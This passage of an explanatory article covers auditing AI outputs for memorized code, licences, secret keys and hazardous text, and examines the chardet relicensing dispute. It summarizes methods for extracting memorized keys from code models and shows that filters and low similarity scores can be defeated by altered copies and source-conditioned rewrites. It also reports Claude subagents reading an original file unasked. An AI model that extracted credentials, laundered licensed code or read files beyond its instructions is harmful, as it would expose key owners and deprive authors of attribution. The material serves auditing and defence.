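The clone detector was good at removing irrelevant links. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 88 percent on one set of tasks and 90 percent on the other, and at 0.8 it was 100 percent on both. Text similarity did worse, with a precision on the first set of 58 percent at the lower threshold and 81 percent at the higher one. The perfect scores evidently rest on few links, since few were highly relevant to begin with. The researchers could not measure recall because nobody knows the true sources of the generated code, so an auditor shouldn't treat an empty result as a sign that the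 code is original.

The tool found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, or 44 percent, and 17 of those licences were wrong. Many of the links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence for the code. Other pages had a licence that covered their text but not the code.

Bifolco and colleagues warn that their tool shows similarity, not origin, and cannot tell which of two matching programs a model wrote. A matching page may be newer than the model, because people also publish generated code. An auditor can avoid some of these false leads by ignoring pages that first appeared after the model's training cutoff.

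### Filters in coding assistants

A coding assistant can run a similar check before the programmer uses the code. According to GitHub's documentation as of 2025, its assistant Copilot can either block suggestions that match public code or show them with links to the matching repositories and their licences. Copilot compares the suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. `mean_positive` has only 133 characters, including whitespace, so a copy would need some matching code around it to reach that length.

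The documentation also lists gaps. The index leaves out private repositories and code on other websites, and GitHub updates it only every few months, so very new code may be missing. Copilot also does not look for sources for suggestions that the programmer has edited.

Filters may also miss code that should be in the index. Xu and colleagues cite an October 2022 complaint that Copilot, with the filter on, had produced large chunks of a programmer's code without attribution. One complaint isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but slightly altered copies may get past the filter, as they did with MemFree.

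Showing the source of matching code is usually better for compliance than blocking it, because a programmer who sees the licence can add the licence notice. Blocking every match also prevents reuse that the licence allows. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers add accurate licence information to copied code and stop suppressing mentions of copyleft. Whether the assistant shows sources or blocks matches, an auditor should check its outputs with a looser matching method than the filter uses.

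### What the court decided in Doe v. GitHub

In the United States, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot and OpenAI's Codex could reproduce their code without attribution. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing or altering copyright management information, including the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms.

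The district court dismissed this claim because the outputs were not identical to the programmers' code. Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes the rule behind the decision. This rule, the identicality requirement, requires the work without the notice to be identical to the original. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, the judge noted that the programmers had not identified any identical copies. They had themselves argued that Copilot produced modified copies more often than verbatim ones.

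Under such a rule, changing one variable name could decide a case. Bersh (2026) still recommended the rule for language models, arguing that the removal of a notice is clear and technically avoidable when an output exactly matches the training data.

In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, even though the complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held for the court that Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from copies of existing works. On this reasoning, even a near-identical output without a notice does not by itself violate section 1202(b).

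A match can still help a plaintiff. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that had supported the defendants in court, points out that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. But the plaintiff must also allege facts showing the removal.

The court did not decide whether near-identical output infringes copyright, and the programmers' remaining claims in this case are for breach of contract. It also did not decide whether the companies removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had not properly raised that argument. The head of the Open Source Initiative, quoted in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), notes that the claim about the licences themselves is still before the district court. A licence audit should therefore continue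 to report missing notices, although they are now weaker evidence for a claim under section 1202(b).

### Whether the model itself is a copy

An output that matches licensed code may also be evidence that the model's weights encode that code. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, argues that extracting a work from a model shows that the weights encode it in some form. American courts have not yet decided whether such weights are a "copy" in the legal sense. A German court found in 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue.

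Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, American courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article discusses, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

If they are right, the effort needed to produce a match matters as much as its length. A function that Copilot suggests in response to an ordinary request would be much stronger evidence than one that appears only after thousands of attempts with the original file as a prompt. Likewise, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* would be more relevant than the much larger memorized share. Even the extractable share may be too high for this purpose, because it includes passages that take up to 100,000 attempts to produce.

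## Auditing outputs for secrets and hazardous text

In a licence audit, a closer match usually makes a stronger case, but this isn't true for secrets or hazardous text. Loose matching produces false alarms about secrets, because a password with one wrong character doesn't work. Strict matching misses hazardous instructions in which every sentence has been rewritten, and these can be just as dangerous as the original.

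### How a clone detector loses a key

Suppose a programmer keeps `mean_positive` in a file that also holds the key to a paid data service. This key is invented:

```python
KEY = "tk_7Qm2Xw9LbR4z"
```

One model reproduces the whole file but gets the last character of the key wrong. More than 99 percent of the characters match, but the key doesn't work. Another model writes a new weather app that copies only the key from the file. A clone detector finds nothing, but anyone who sees the app's code can use the key to run up a bill on the programmer's account.

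Normalization makes this worse. With placeholders for names and literals, the line becomes:

```
V = N
```

The right key, the wrong key and `limit = 100` all produce this same line. The harmless output therefore matches the file exactly, and the detector has erased the key the auditor needed to find.

An output that gets 11 of a key's 12 random characters right is good evidence of memorization, because a match that close is very unlikely to happen by luck. The model may produce the correct key on another attempt, or an attacker could try every string that differs from the output in one character. If the key uses only upper- and lowercase letters and digits, there are only 732 of these strings (12 × 61). An auditor should count the output as memorized but not as a leak.

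### Patterns, randomness and exact lookup

Secret detectors examine the string itself rather than the code around it. According to *Tales from the Git* (2023), the mainstream approach is to look for strings that appear random or that match a regular expression, which describes a string's format. Many providers give their keys a fixed format. For example, an access key ID for Amazon's cloud service has four fixed letters followed by 16 capital letters or digits.

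Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, applied four filters to the output of coding assistants. The first keeps only strings in the right format. The second measures randomness by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, not counting any fixed prefix. In the researchers' test of GitHub Copilot, strings below 2.34 bits per character failed. The third filter rejects simple sequences such as "AAAA" and "ABCD", and the fourth rejects strings that contain a common word of at least four letters. These are the results for four strings of 12 characters:

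| String | Entropy in bits | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| `7Qm2Xw9LbR4z` | 3.58 | none |
| `XXXXXXXXXBBB` | 0.81 | entropy filter |
| `abcdefghijkl` | 3.58 | sequence filter |
| `examplevalue` | 2.86 | word filter |

The start of the alphabet scores as high as the random key because the entropy formula depends only on how often each character occurs, not on the order. An entropy check alone would fail to filter out many placeholders.

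A string that passes all four filters looks like a real key, but a model that has seen thousands of keys can invent another in the same format. The auditor therefore has to look the string up in the training data or, if that is secret, in public code. An exact match is very strong evidence of copying. There are about 8 × 10²⁴ ways to fill the 16 free characters of an Amazon key ID, so two people will not come up with the same one independently, as they might with `mean_positive`.

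Another possibility is that the key was in the prompt. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a credential printed by a program can end up in an AI agent's context window, which holds everything the model is working with. An agent that repeats the credential has leaked it without having memorized it. As with licensed code, the matching copy may also be newer than the model, so the auditor should look for a copy from before the training cutoff.

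The last step is to exclude placeholders and the test keys that providers print in their documentation. Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, discarded any string with more than 100 results on GitHub, reasoning that sensitive information seldom appears in so many places. The rule is sensible, but it would also discard a real key from a widely copied file.

These methods don't work well for passwords that people choose themselves. Such passwords often contain words, so the word filter rejects them, and they follow no provider's format. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) has a separate category for secrets that fit no standard format. To find a password like `sunflower22`, an auditor usually needs a list of the actual passwords.

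### From plausible keys to real ones

Niu and colleagues tested Codex, the OpenAI model that Copilot used at the time. They collected 2,560 responses to 512 prompts, narrowed them to 124 with a statistical filter and a GitHub search, and checked those by hand. They confirmed 43 leaks of personal information. Only four were secrets such as passwords, and these came from 625 responses to prompts about secrets. The paper's headline figure of about 8 percent is the number of leaks divided by the number of prompts, while the rate per response is 1.7 percent. The researchers suggest secrets were rare because GitHub scans for them and warns their owners.

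Huang and colleagues looked only for keys. They tested six tools in 2023 and early 2024 with 900 code files and 18 types of key:

| Tool | Plausible keys | Also found on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 (7%) |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 (14%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| Stable Code 3B | 52 | 11 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 444 | 8 (2%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 4 (4%) |

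Copilot's count is high partly because it offered up to ten suggestions at a time. Of its 200 matches, 103 were the key that belonged in the file and 97 came from elsewhere.

The two valid credentials reported in the study's abstract were both examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe. For ethical reasons, the researchers tried only three types of key, all of which developers use to test payment services. They therefore confirmed no working private keys, though they left the keys that would have mattered most untested.

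Huang and colleagues also conclude that Copilot's filter for public code cannot effectively prevent these leaks, because the rates of memorized keys fell only slightly. But the filter halved the number of plausible keys, to 1,396, and about 5 percent of those were memorized. It therefore cut the number of memorized keys by about two thirds, from roughly 200 to 70, which is inadequate but still useful.

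Nie and colleagues (2025) developed a method for open models that uses token probabilities to tell memorized keys from invented ones and steer the model towards the memorized ones. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which needs only a model's outputs, on small models they had trained on known keys. Most of the plausible keys that either method produced were invented. Depending on the provider, 2 to 10 percent of the candidates from the older method were real, compared with 2 to 24 percent from the new one. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older one had to work on a stand-in for the model under test.

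Zhao and colleagues then tested three newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B returned three keys that also appear in public code on GitHub, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two, and OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one. The researchers did not check whether the keys still work. These six matches suggest that newer models still have the problem, but they don't show how often it happens.

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, do give rates, for three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1). The table shows the average results per model for secret keys:

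| Stage | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 400 | 400 |
| Strings a language-model judge found plausible | 181 | 302 |
| Strings with 1 to 100 results on GitHub | 10 | 8 |
| Leaks confirmed by two researchers | 8 | 6 |

An auditor who counted every plausible string as a leak would have reported more than 20 times as many leaks for the OpenAI models and 50 times as many for DeepSeek's. The confirmed figures, 2 and 1.5 percent of test cases respectively, are probably too low, because owners tend to delete leaked keys they discover, and a search of today's GitHub can't find keys deleted after the model was trained.

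The rates also depend on how hard the auditor tries to extract secrets. On the same models, the older procedure from *CodexLeaks* found secrets in 6.1 of every 1,000 responses, while the newer one found them in 13.6. Both figures include user names, which are hardly secrets on their own. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because both procedures aim to provoke leaks.

### Planted secrets

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a secret in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call such a string a canary. The developer picks a random value, inserts it a chosen number of times, trains the model and checks how likely the model considers that value compared with all the others it could have been. The result is the canary's exposure:

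exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The most likely value has rank 1. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, which gives these exposures:

| Rank | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely and the exposure is usually about 1. Each additional point halves the chance of getting an exposure that high by luck. Exposure is the conformal p-value on a logarithmic scale. The p-value is the rank divided by the number of possible values, so an exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000. The values that the developer did not pick are ideal matched controls because any of them could have been the canary.

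Researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model ranked this one as the most likely. The second most likely number differed by one digit and was about a fifteenth as likely, and the other top candidates were also close variants. This supports treating a nearly correct key in a model's output as a sign of memorization.

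A secret can have high exposure and still not appear in the model's output. In the same experiment, the model assigned the highest probability to 0 as the first digit, so it would not have produced the number by always choosing the most likely option. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants canaries in fine-tuning data, therefore measures separately whether the model outputs the code.

Google used the method to test Smart Compose, a model trained on the emails of millions of users that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into training data of a billion word sequences. A canary inserted once had negligible exposure, and one inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, far too low for the researchers' methods to extract it.

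Carlini and colleagues found much stronger memorization in a small translation model, which fully memorized its canary after four insertions. A canary result therefore applies only to one model and training process, and to secrets that occur about as often as the canary did. It is weak evidence of whether a model has memorized a real key that programmers have copied into hundreds of files. Only someone who controls the training data can plant canaries, so outside auditors have to rely on the searches described above.

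### Why matching works poorly for hazardous text

Hazardous text means passages that would help someone cause serious harm, such as working instructions for a weapon. A bread recipe has the same structure and is safer to print:

- Original: "Bake the loaf at 220 degrees for 35 minutes."
- Altered copy: "Bake the loaf at 120 degrees for 35 minutes."
- Paraphrase: "Give the dough just over half an hour in an oven set to 220."

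Any measure of shared text ranks the altered copy above the paraphrase, even though only the paraphrase still produces bread. The altered copy differs from the original recipe in a single digit, which is enough to leave the dough raw, while the paraphrase shares only a few scattered words with the original.

Results for other material suggest that a text search could miss much of the hazardous text in a model's outputs. Lee and colleagues' detector missed most reused ideas in prose, and text comparison missed most of the copied functions that Meeus and colleagues found by running the code. Neither study was about hazardous text, so the case against using text matching to find it rests on analogy rather than measured error rates. The analogy seems sound because a chatbot asked for instructions normally explains them in its own words.

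Exact search also raises false alarms, because a document about a dangerous process consists largely of harmless material, such as definitions, safety warnings and standard laboratory technique, much of which is also in textbooks. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 answers to science questions contain hazardous instructions, two of them copied word for word from the reference corpus, and that 1,000 harmless answers share a textbook passage with the corpus. An exact search would flag 1,002 answers, only two of them correctly, and would miss the other eight hazardous answers.

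The auditor can discard passages that also occur in ordinary textbooks, much as MOSS discards known boilerplate. This removes most of the false alarms but finds none of the missing eight. Embeddings can find paraphrases, but they mainly capture topic, so they may also flag warnings about a hazard. A language-model judge could instead assess whether an answer gives usable help with something dangerous. This is a better test and doesn't require a reference corpus.

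Matching is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether certain documents were successfully removed from the training data. If the model reproduces a long passage from one of them that wasn't in the prompt, a copy must have remained in the training data. Unlike a judge that only rates the danger of an answer, matching also identifies the document, so the developer can look for the copy.

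### Who should hold the reference corpus

This check requires the hazardous documents, and a well-organized collection of them would be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it. The developer may already have the documents it removed from its training data, but it has an interest in finding no matches. A government institute or a specialized laboratory would be more independent and may have better security, but the developer would then have to share its model's outputs.

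Hashed fingerprints could avoid some of this. The custodian of the corpus would run Winnowing on the documents and share only the hashes, and the auditor would hash the model's outputs in the same way and look for matches. The protection this gives depends on the length of the hashed strings. There are fewer than 8 billion strings of five printable characters, so an ordinary computer can hash all of them and use the results to recover much of the original text from the fingerprints.

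Nobody can try every possible 50-character string, but people can still test guesses. Anyone with a copy of a published document could check whether it is on the list, so the list would reveal which known documents experts consider dangerous. Someone who has part of a passage could also guess the next few characters and check them against the fingerprints.

The custodian can prevent such guessing by mixing a secret key into the hash function, but then only the custodian can hash the outputs, so it has to see them. Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties learn which items they share and nothing about the rest. All these schemes find only exact matches, so they miss paraphrases, which produce different hashes.

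Hashing works much better for secrets, where the auditor wants an exact match. A company could give an auditor hashes of its active keys to check outputs against without revealing the keys, because a long random key is practically impossible to guess. Short passwords would not be safe, since there are only about 209 billion combinations of eight lowercase letters and a fast computer can try them all in minutes.

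### Copying and capability

A model can be dangerous without copying anything. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. To limit misuse, it had removed cyberattack material from the training data and, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports, from the practice environments for reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

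| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals raised the model's task failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The rest probably came largely from better general programming, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging it.

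The result is weaker evidence about models that never see hacking material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If K3 learned from hacking material, K3.1 Pro started with that knowledge, whatever Moonshot removed afterwards.

A search for copies of the removed material could find nothing in the outputs of a model that solves 81 percent of these tasks, because an attack on a particular program usually requires new code. A model can also recite a dangerous passage that it could not have worked out or adapted. Evaluators therefore have to give a model tasks to learn what it can do. British and American government institutes did this for K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

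## What a low similarity score cannot show

People also cite low similarity scores as proof that code is independent. In March 2026 this led to a public dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text.

### The chardet dispute

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012 and had long wanted to change the licence, which had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He rewrote chardet in five days with Anthropic's Claude and released it as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence.

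In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes Pilgrim's objection that the "complete rewrite" was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code. This was not a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what the old program does and a second team that has never seen its code writes the new one.

Blanchard agreed that there had been no such separation. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code is independent, and that he could show its independence by measuring the code. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that the maximum similarity JPlag measured between version 7.0.0 and the previous release was 1.29 percent, while comparisons of other releases mostly gave 80 to 93 percent.

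The measurement itself seems sound. Blanchard later published everything JPlag had matched, which came to 47 tokens in three places, none of which suggests copying. One was a block of import statements, one was the setup of a command-line tool, and the third paired a list of language codes with unrelated assignments.

He was also right to cite the maximum rather than the average. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code of version 5.2.0 unchanged and added a large amount of new code. JPlag's average similarity for the two versions is 3.3 percent, because that measure divides the overlap by their combined length. The maximum, which is the matched share of whichever program is more fully covered, is 80 percent. Anyone who saw only the average could have taken version 6.0.0 for a new program.

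### What Claude had already seen

Old code could have influenced the new version through Blanchard's knowledge, Claude's training, or files that Claude read during the work. JPlag's score gives no information about any of these.

Blanchard states that Claude's training data includes chardet. Willison considers this very likely but says there is no way to confirm it. When Blanchard had Claude describe the old library from memory, it explained the design in detail but left out several components and invented names such as `ME_ONE` for states that have only numbers in the code. Blanchard takes this as a sign that the model cannot reliably reconstruct the source. This is weak evidence because he asked for a description, not code. A prefix attack on the old files, with matched controls, would have tested his claim directly.

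In his first reply, Blanchard wrote that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree. His session logs show that Claude later read some old files. He told it to look at three files of data and training code that he had mostly written himself. Two days after the detection engine was finished, Claude's subagents (helper processes it starts for smaller tasks) also read all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` without his asking. The logs show no access to the old core detection code. These details, which Blanchard published himself, are much more informative about Claude's exposure to the old code than the 1.29 percent.

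Blanchard's best argument for independence is that the two designs differ. The old library ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping track of its own confidence, while the new one passes the text through 12 steps in sequence. Other detectors, including one written from scratch for Firefox, also use the same basic techniques as version 7.0.0, as Blanchard points out, so those techniques are poor evidence of copying.

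People still disagree about the licence. Willison leans towards accepting the rewrite and quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis for requiring the LGPL because nobody had identified protected material that survived in the new code. Corbet gives a counterexample to using the score. If a language model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be low, but most people would still say the new code derived from the old. Fontana may be right about this program even if a low score could not prove it.

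### Rewrites made with the original in view

Testing whether a low similarity score shows independence requires rewrites whose origin is certain. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) produced 69 of them in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave coding agents the full source code of six copyleft Python projects and had them rewrite it in the same language. Because the agents worked from the original code, none of the rewrites is independent, whatever its score.

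In 54 cases the agents had to rebuild the project from the ground up. Three agents, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, each rewrote every project three times. The table shows JPlag's similarity to the original, averaged over the two directions of comparison:

| Project | Lowest | Median | Highest | Below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 |
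| Algo (private networks) | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek (an AI agent) | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate (translation) | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Heretic (altering language models) | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25 percent, and 34 of those 42 also passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's. The tests run only 20 to 58 percent of the original's lines, so a program that passes them may still behave differently in cases they don't cover.

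JPlag still works on lighter rewrites. When the agents kept the original file layout, the median similarity was 64 percent, which would make most auditors look more closely. A high score is still good evidence of copying, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because JPlag compares program text and a thorough rewrite changes nearly all of it.

### How much evidence a low score gives

A low score is weak evidence that the code is independent. Moumoula and colleagues compared rewrites of different projects with each other to see how JPlag scores unrelated code. The median similarity was 3.0 percent and the highest was 10.5 percent. But 22 of the 54 rewrites also scored 10.5 percent or lower when compared with their own originals.

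Suppose an auditor thinks at first that a program is equally likely to be independent or a ground-up rewrite made with the source in view. Suppose also that independent programs always score 10.5 percent or less. The study's figures then imply the following:

| Reported result | Share of the study's rewrites that achieve it | Chance that the program is independent |
|---|---|---|
| One run at 10.5% or less | 41% | 71% |
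| One run below 25% | 78% | 56% |
| Lowest of three runs below 25% | 100% | 50% |

The first result raises the auditor's confidence from 50 to 71 percent, which is far from proof. The last has no value as evidence. In each of the 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored below 25 percent, so anyone who can choose which run to publish can expect to have a low score to report. The reader usually can't tell whether the published run was chosen for its score.

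Chardet's 1.29 percent is lower than the score of any rewrite in the study, but it is not strong evidence of independence because the typical score for unrelated code was also higher, at 3.0 percent. The study does not establish whether independent authors or agents with the source in view are more likely to produce a score that low. Five of the study's six projects are applications built on machine-learning libraries, while chardet consists mainly of its own algorithms. An agent may find code like chardet's easier or harder to rewrite without leaving similarities.

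### The same request can give very different scores

The Claude agent rewrote Algo three times with the same instructions, and the results scored 2.2, 38.7 and 48.2 percent. Somebody who saw only the first rewrite would reach a different conclusion from somebody who saw only the last.

Moumoula and colleagues found that 61 percent of the variance in the 54 scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration (the same project, agent and instructions). The project accounted for 14 percent, the agent for 0.1 percent, and particular combinations of project and agent for the remaining 25 percent.

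These shares are close to what chance alone would give. With 18 configurations of three runs each, differences between repeated runs would account for about 68 percent of the variation on average (36 of 53 degrees of freedom) if the project and the agent had no effect. The study therefore provides no good evidence that one of these agents produces lower scores than another, but it also has too few runs to rule out a difference.

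The variation often changes the verdict. The three runs fell on both sides of the threshold in 7 of the 18 configurations when it was set at 25 percent, in 12 when it was 15 percent, and in 5 when it was 30 percent.

The scores varied between runs because the rewrites differed; JPlag gives the same two programs the same score every time. In the Heretic run that scored 80.4 percent, the finished version still contained files from the original, so the high score was correct. Some agents also restructured the code a second time while fixing failed tests. These two explanations don't account for all the variation. With Heretic excluded, differences between repeated runs still account for 52 percent of the variance, and 4 of the remaining 15 configurations have runs both above and below 25 percent.

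### Why shared details looked like evidence of origin

Smaller details may still reveal a program's source when its text no longer does. Moumoula and colleagues looked at the outside libraries a program imports and at a selection of distinctive details, such as unusual strings and numbers, names of library functions, and configuration settings.

This looked promising at first. On average, the rewrites shared 54 percent of the original's imports and 48 percent of its distinctive details, while unrelated projects shared 10 and 13 percent. Even among the 42 rewrites with low JPlag scores, 93 percent shared more details with the original than any unrelated project did.

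A comparison with unrelated projects cannot show whether similarities came from the original or from the requirements of the task. A face-swapping program shares little with a program that translates PDF files, regardless of who wrote either one. But a rewrite of a face-swapping program and one written independently will probably both import OpenCV, a standard image-processing library.

One of the researchers therefore wrote a control for each project, a new program that does the same job and passes the same tests. The controls contained 54 percent of the originals' imports, the same share as the rewrites. They also contained 50 percent of a larger selection of distinctive details, compared with 44 percent for the rewrites.

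The AUC for telling the rewrites from the controls was 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for the distinctive details, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This suggests that the imports and details that had seemed to come from the original were mostly a result of the task.

The controls are not fully independent. Their author had read the original projects, wrote the specifications from that knowledge, and added more code after seeing the first results. For Deep-Live-Cam, the added code reversed the result. The rewrites shared more details with the original than the first version of the control did (by 8.3 percentage points), but fewer than the extended version did (by 2.5 points). The controls also had to score zero on JPlag, which may have led the author to avoid natural solutions.

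The study also has only six controls, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, from 0.28 to 0.65 for imports and from 0.15 to 0.67 for the details. A useful signal could still exist, since the Algo rewrites shared 31.5 percentage points more details with the original than the control did, and the difference remained large (25.8 points) when the researchers looked only at a module that the control fully covered. The study gives good reason to reject unrelated projects as the only baseline, but it does not establish that imports and constants are useless.

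### Launder-Bench

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Launder-Bench*, with many more controls. They had a coding agent produce 1,128 rewrites of 282 real repositories, 199 in Python and 83 in Java. Some of the rewrites were in a different programming language from the original. The agent could not see the source code while rewriting, but it worked from descriptions drawn from each repository, so the rewrites still derive from their sources.

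As controls, the researchers collected 1,244 repositories with similar purposes. They screened these for copied code but did not trace their history, so some may not be fully independent. A detector then had to score a rewrite as more similar to its source than to a control.

The researchers measured this by AUROC (also called AUC), the share of comparisons in which a real rewrite scores higher than a control pair. Suppose a detector gives three rewrites scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 against their sources, and gives two control pairs 0.7 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both control scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.3 are higher than only the 0.2. The rewrites therefore score higher in four of the six possible comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.67. The best detector had about the same AUROC on the whole benchmark.

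In a second task, the detector received a rewrite and 20 candidate repositories, one of which was the true source. The table shows the results for five detectors. The first three are embedding models, and the other two compare the words in the code:

| Detector | AUROC | True source ranked first | Credited after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.66 | 22% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.59 | 9% | 2% |
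| CodeBERT | 0.58 | 6% | 1% |
| Weighted word frequencies (TF–IDF) | 0.49 | 5% | 0% |
| Shared vocabulary (Jaccard) | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.29 means the controls usually looked more like the rewrite than the real source did. Several specialized clone detectors reached 0.50 to 0.63, but they could process only 60 to 368 of the 1,128 rewrites, so their results are not comparable with those in the table.

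Translation between programming languages only partly explains UniXcoder's low overall AUROC. Its AUROC was 0.83 when the source and the rewrite were both in Java, but only 0.64 when both were in Python.

### Why ranking first is not proof

One of the 20 candidates always comes first, even if none of them is the source. Random guessing would put the true source first 5 percent of the time. UniXcoder ranks it first 22 percent of the time, but an auditor who always accepted its first choice would still accuse the wrong project in 78 percent of cases.

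The result also depends on how many candidates there are. When Hu and colleagues chose the other candidates at random, UniXcoder ranked the true source first 84 percent of the time with two candidates, 42 percent with 20, and 7 percent with all 1,382 repositories. The rewrites had not changed. A larger collection simply contains more projects that happen to look similar. (The 22 percent in the table is lower than 42 percent because the benchmark deliberately includes projects with similar purposes.)

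The researchers therefore added a second condition. To get credit, a detector must rank the true source first and also give the rewrite a higher score than any control gets when compared with that source. Without this condition, a high score could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence. For example, CodeBERT gave the Python cryptography library jwcrypto and its rewrite a similarity of 0.9956, but one of the controls scored 0.9958.

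With this condition, the three embedding models correctly identified only 1 to 2 percent of the sources. The condition is probably too strict, because the controls are complete projects, while a typical rewrite is only about 1 percent as long as its source. For most sources, the threshold comes from five controls, so if the rewrites were comparable with complete projects, roughly one wrong match in six would exceed it by chance. With UniXcoder, only 0.4 percent of wrong matches did. A lower threshold would identify more of the true sources but also accept more false ones, and with an AUROC of 0.66, UniXcoder would not be reliable at any threshold.

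A threshold did not prevent all false accusations. In a small test with a different set of thresholds, the researchers removed the true source from the candidates for 20 rewrites, so the right answer was always "none of these". CodeBERT still matched a rewrite to a repository five times, and UniXcoder did so twice.

Such rewrites may still be traceable despite these results. The three embedding models date from 2020 to 2022, and the benchmark's main comparison does not include a current language model as a judge. The rewrites are also short and reproduce the tested behaviour of a much larger project, sometimes only in part, so little of the source may be left to find. But when the researchers compared the rewrites with only the tested parts of each source, UniXcoder's results barely improved.

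### What carries over to memorization audits

In both studies, the agents worked from material that the researchers supplied, so they did not have to recall anything from training. Moumoula and colleagues note that the models may also have seen these public projects during training, and that the study cannot separate what an agent recalled from what it read. The rewrites are therefore not examples of memorization, and the 42 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often memorized code gets a low score.

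That share could be very different for recalled code. The agents were told to change the original, while completing a function doesn't require a model to alter code it has memorized. The study by Meeus and colleagues is better evidence about memorization. In it, text comparison missed most of the functions that OLMo 3's behaviour indicated it had memorized. That result makes a low score weak evidence against memorization too.

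The lesson about controls applies more directly. An unrelated function is a poor baseline for a memorized one, just as a PDF translator is a poor baseline for a face-swapping program, so the auditor needs a reference model's answer to the same task. When auditing a coding agent, the auditor also has to check which files the agent opened, because copying from those files is not evidence of memorization.

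Run-to-run variation also matters when testing for memorization. For a short passage, the auditor can use the model's token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly, but this doesn't work for a whole repository, which the auditor has to generate several times.

### How to report a low score

A report should state how many runs there were, give the score of each, and explain how the published one was chosen. For the Claude rewrites of Algo, this means reporting 2.2, 38.7 and 48.2 percent, not just "below 25 percent" or the average. The report should also name its similarity measure, because the same two versions of chardet scored 3.3 percent on one measure and 80 percent on another.

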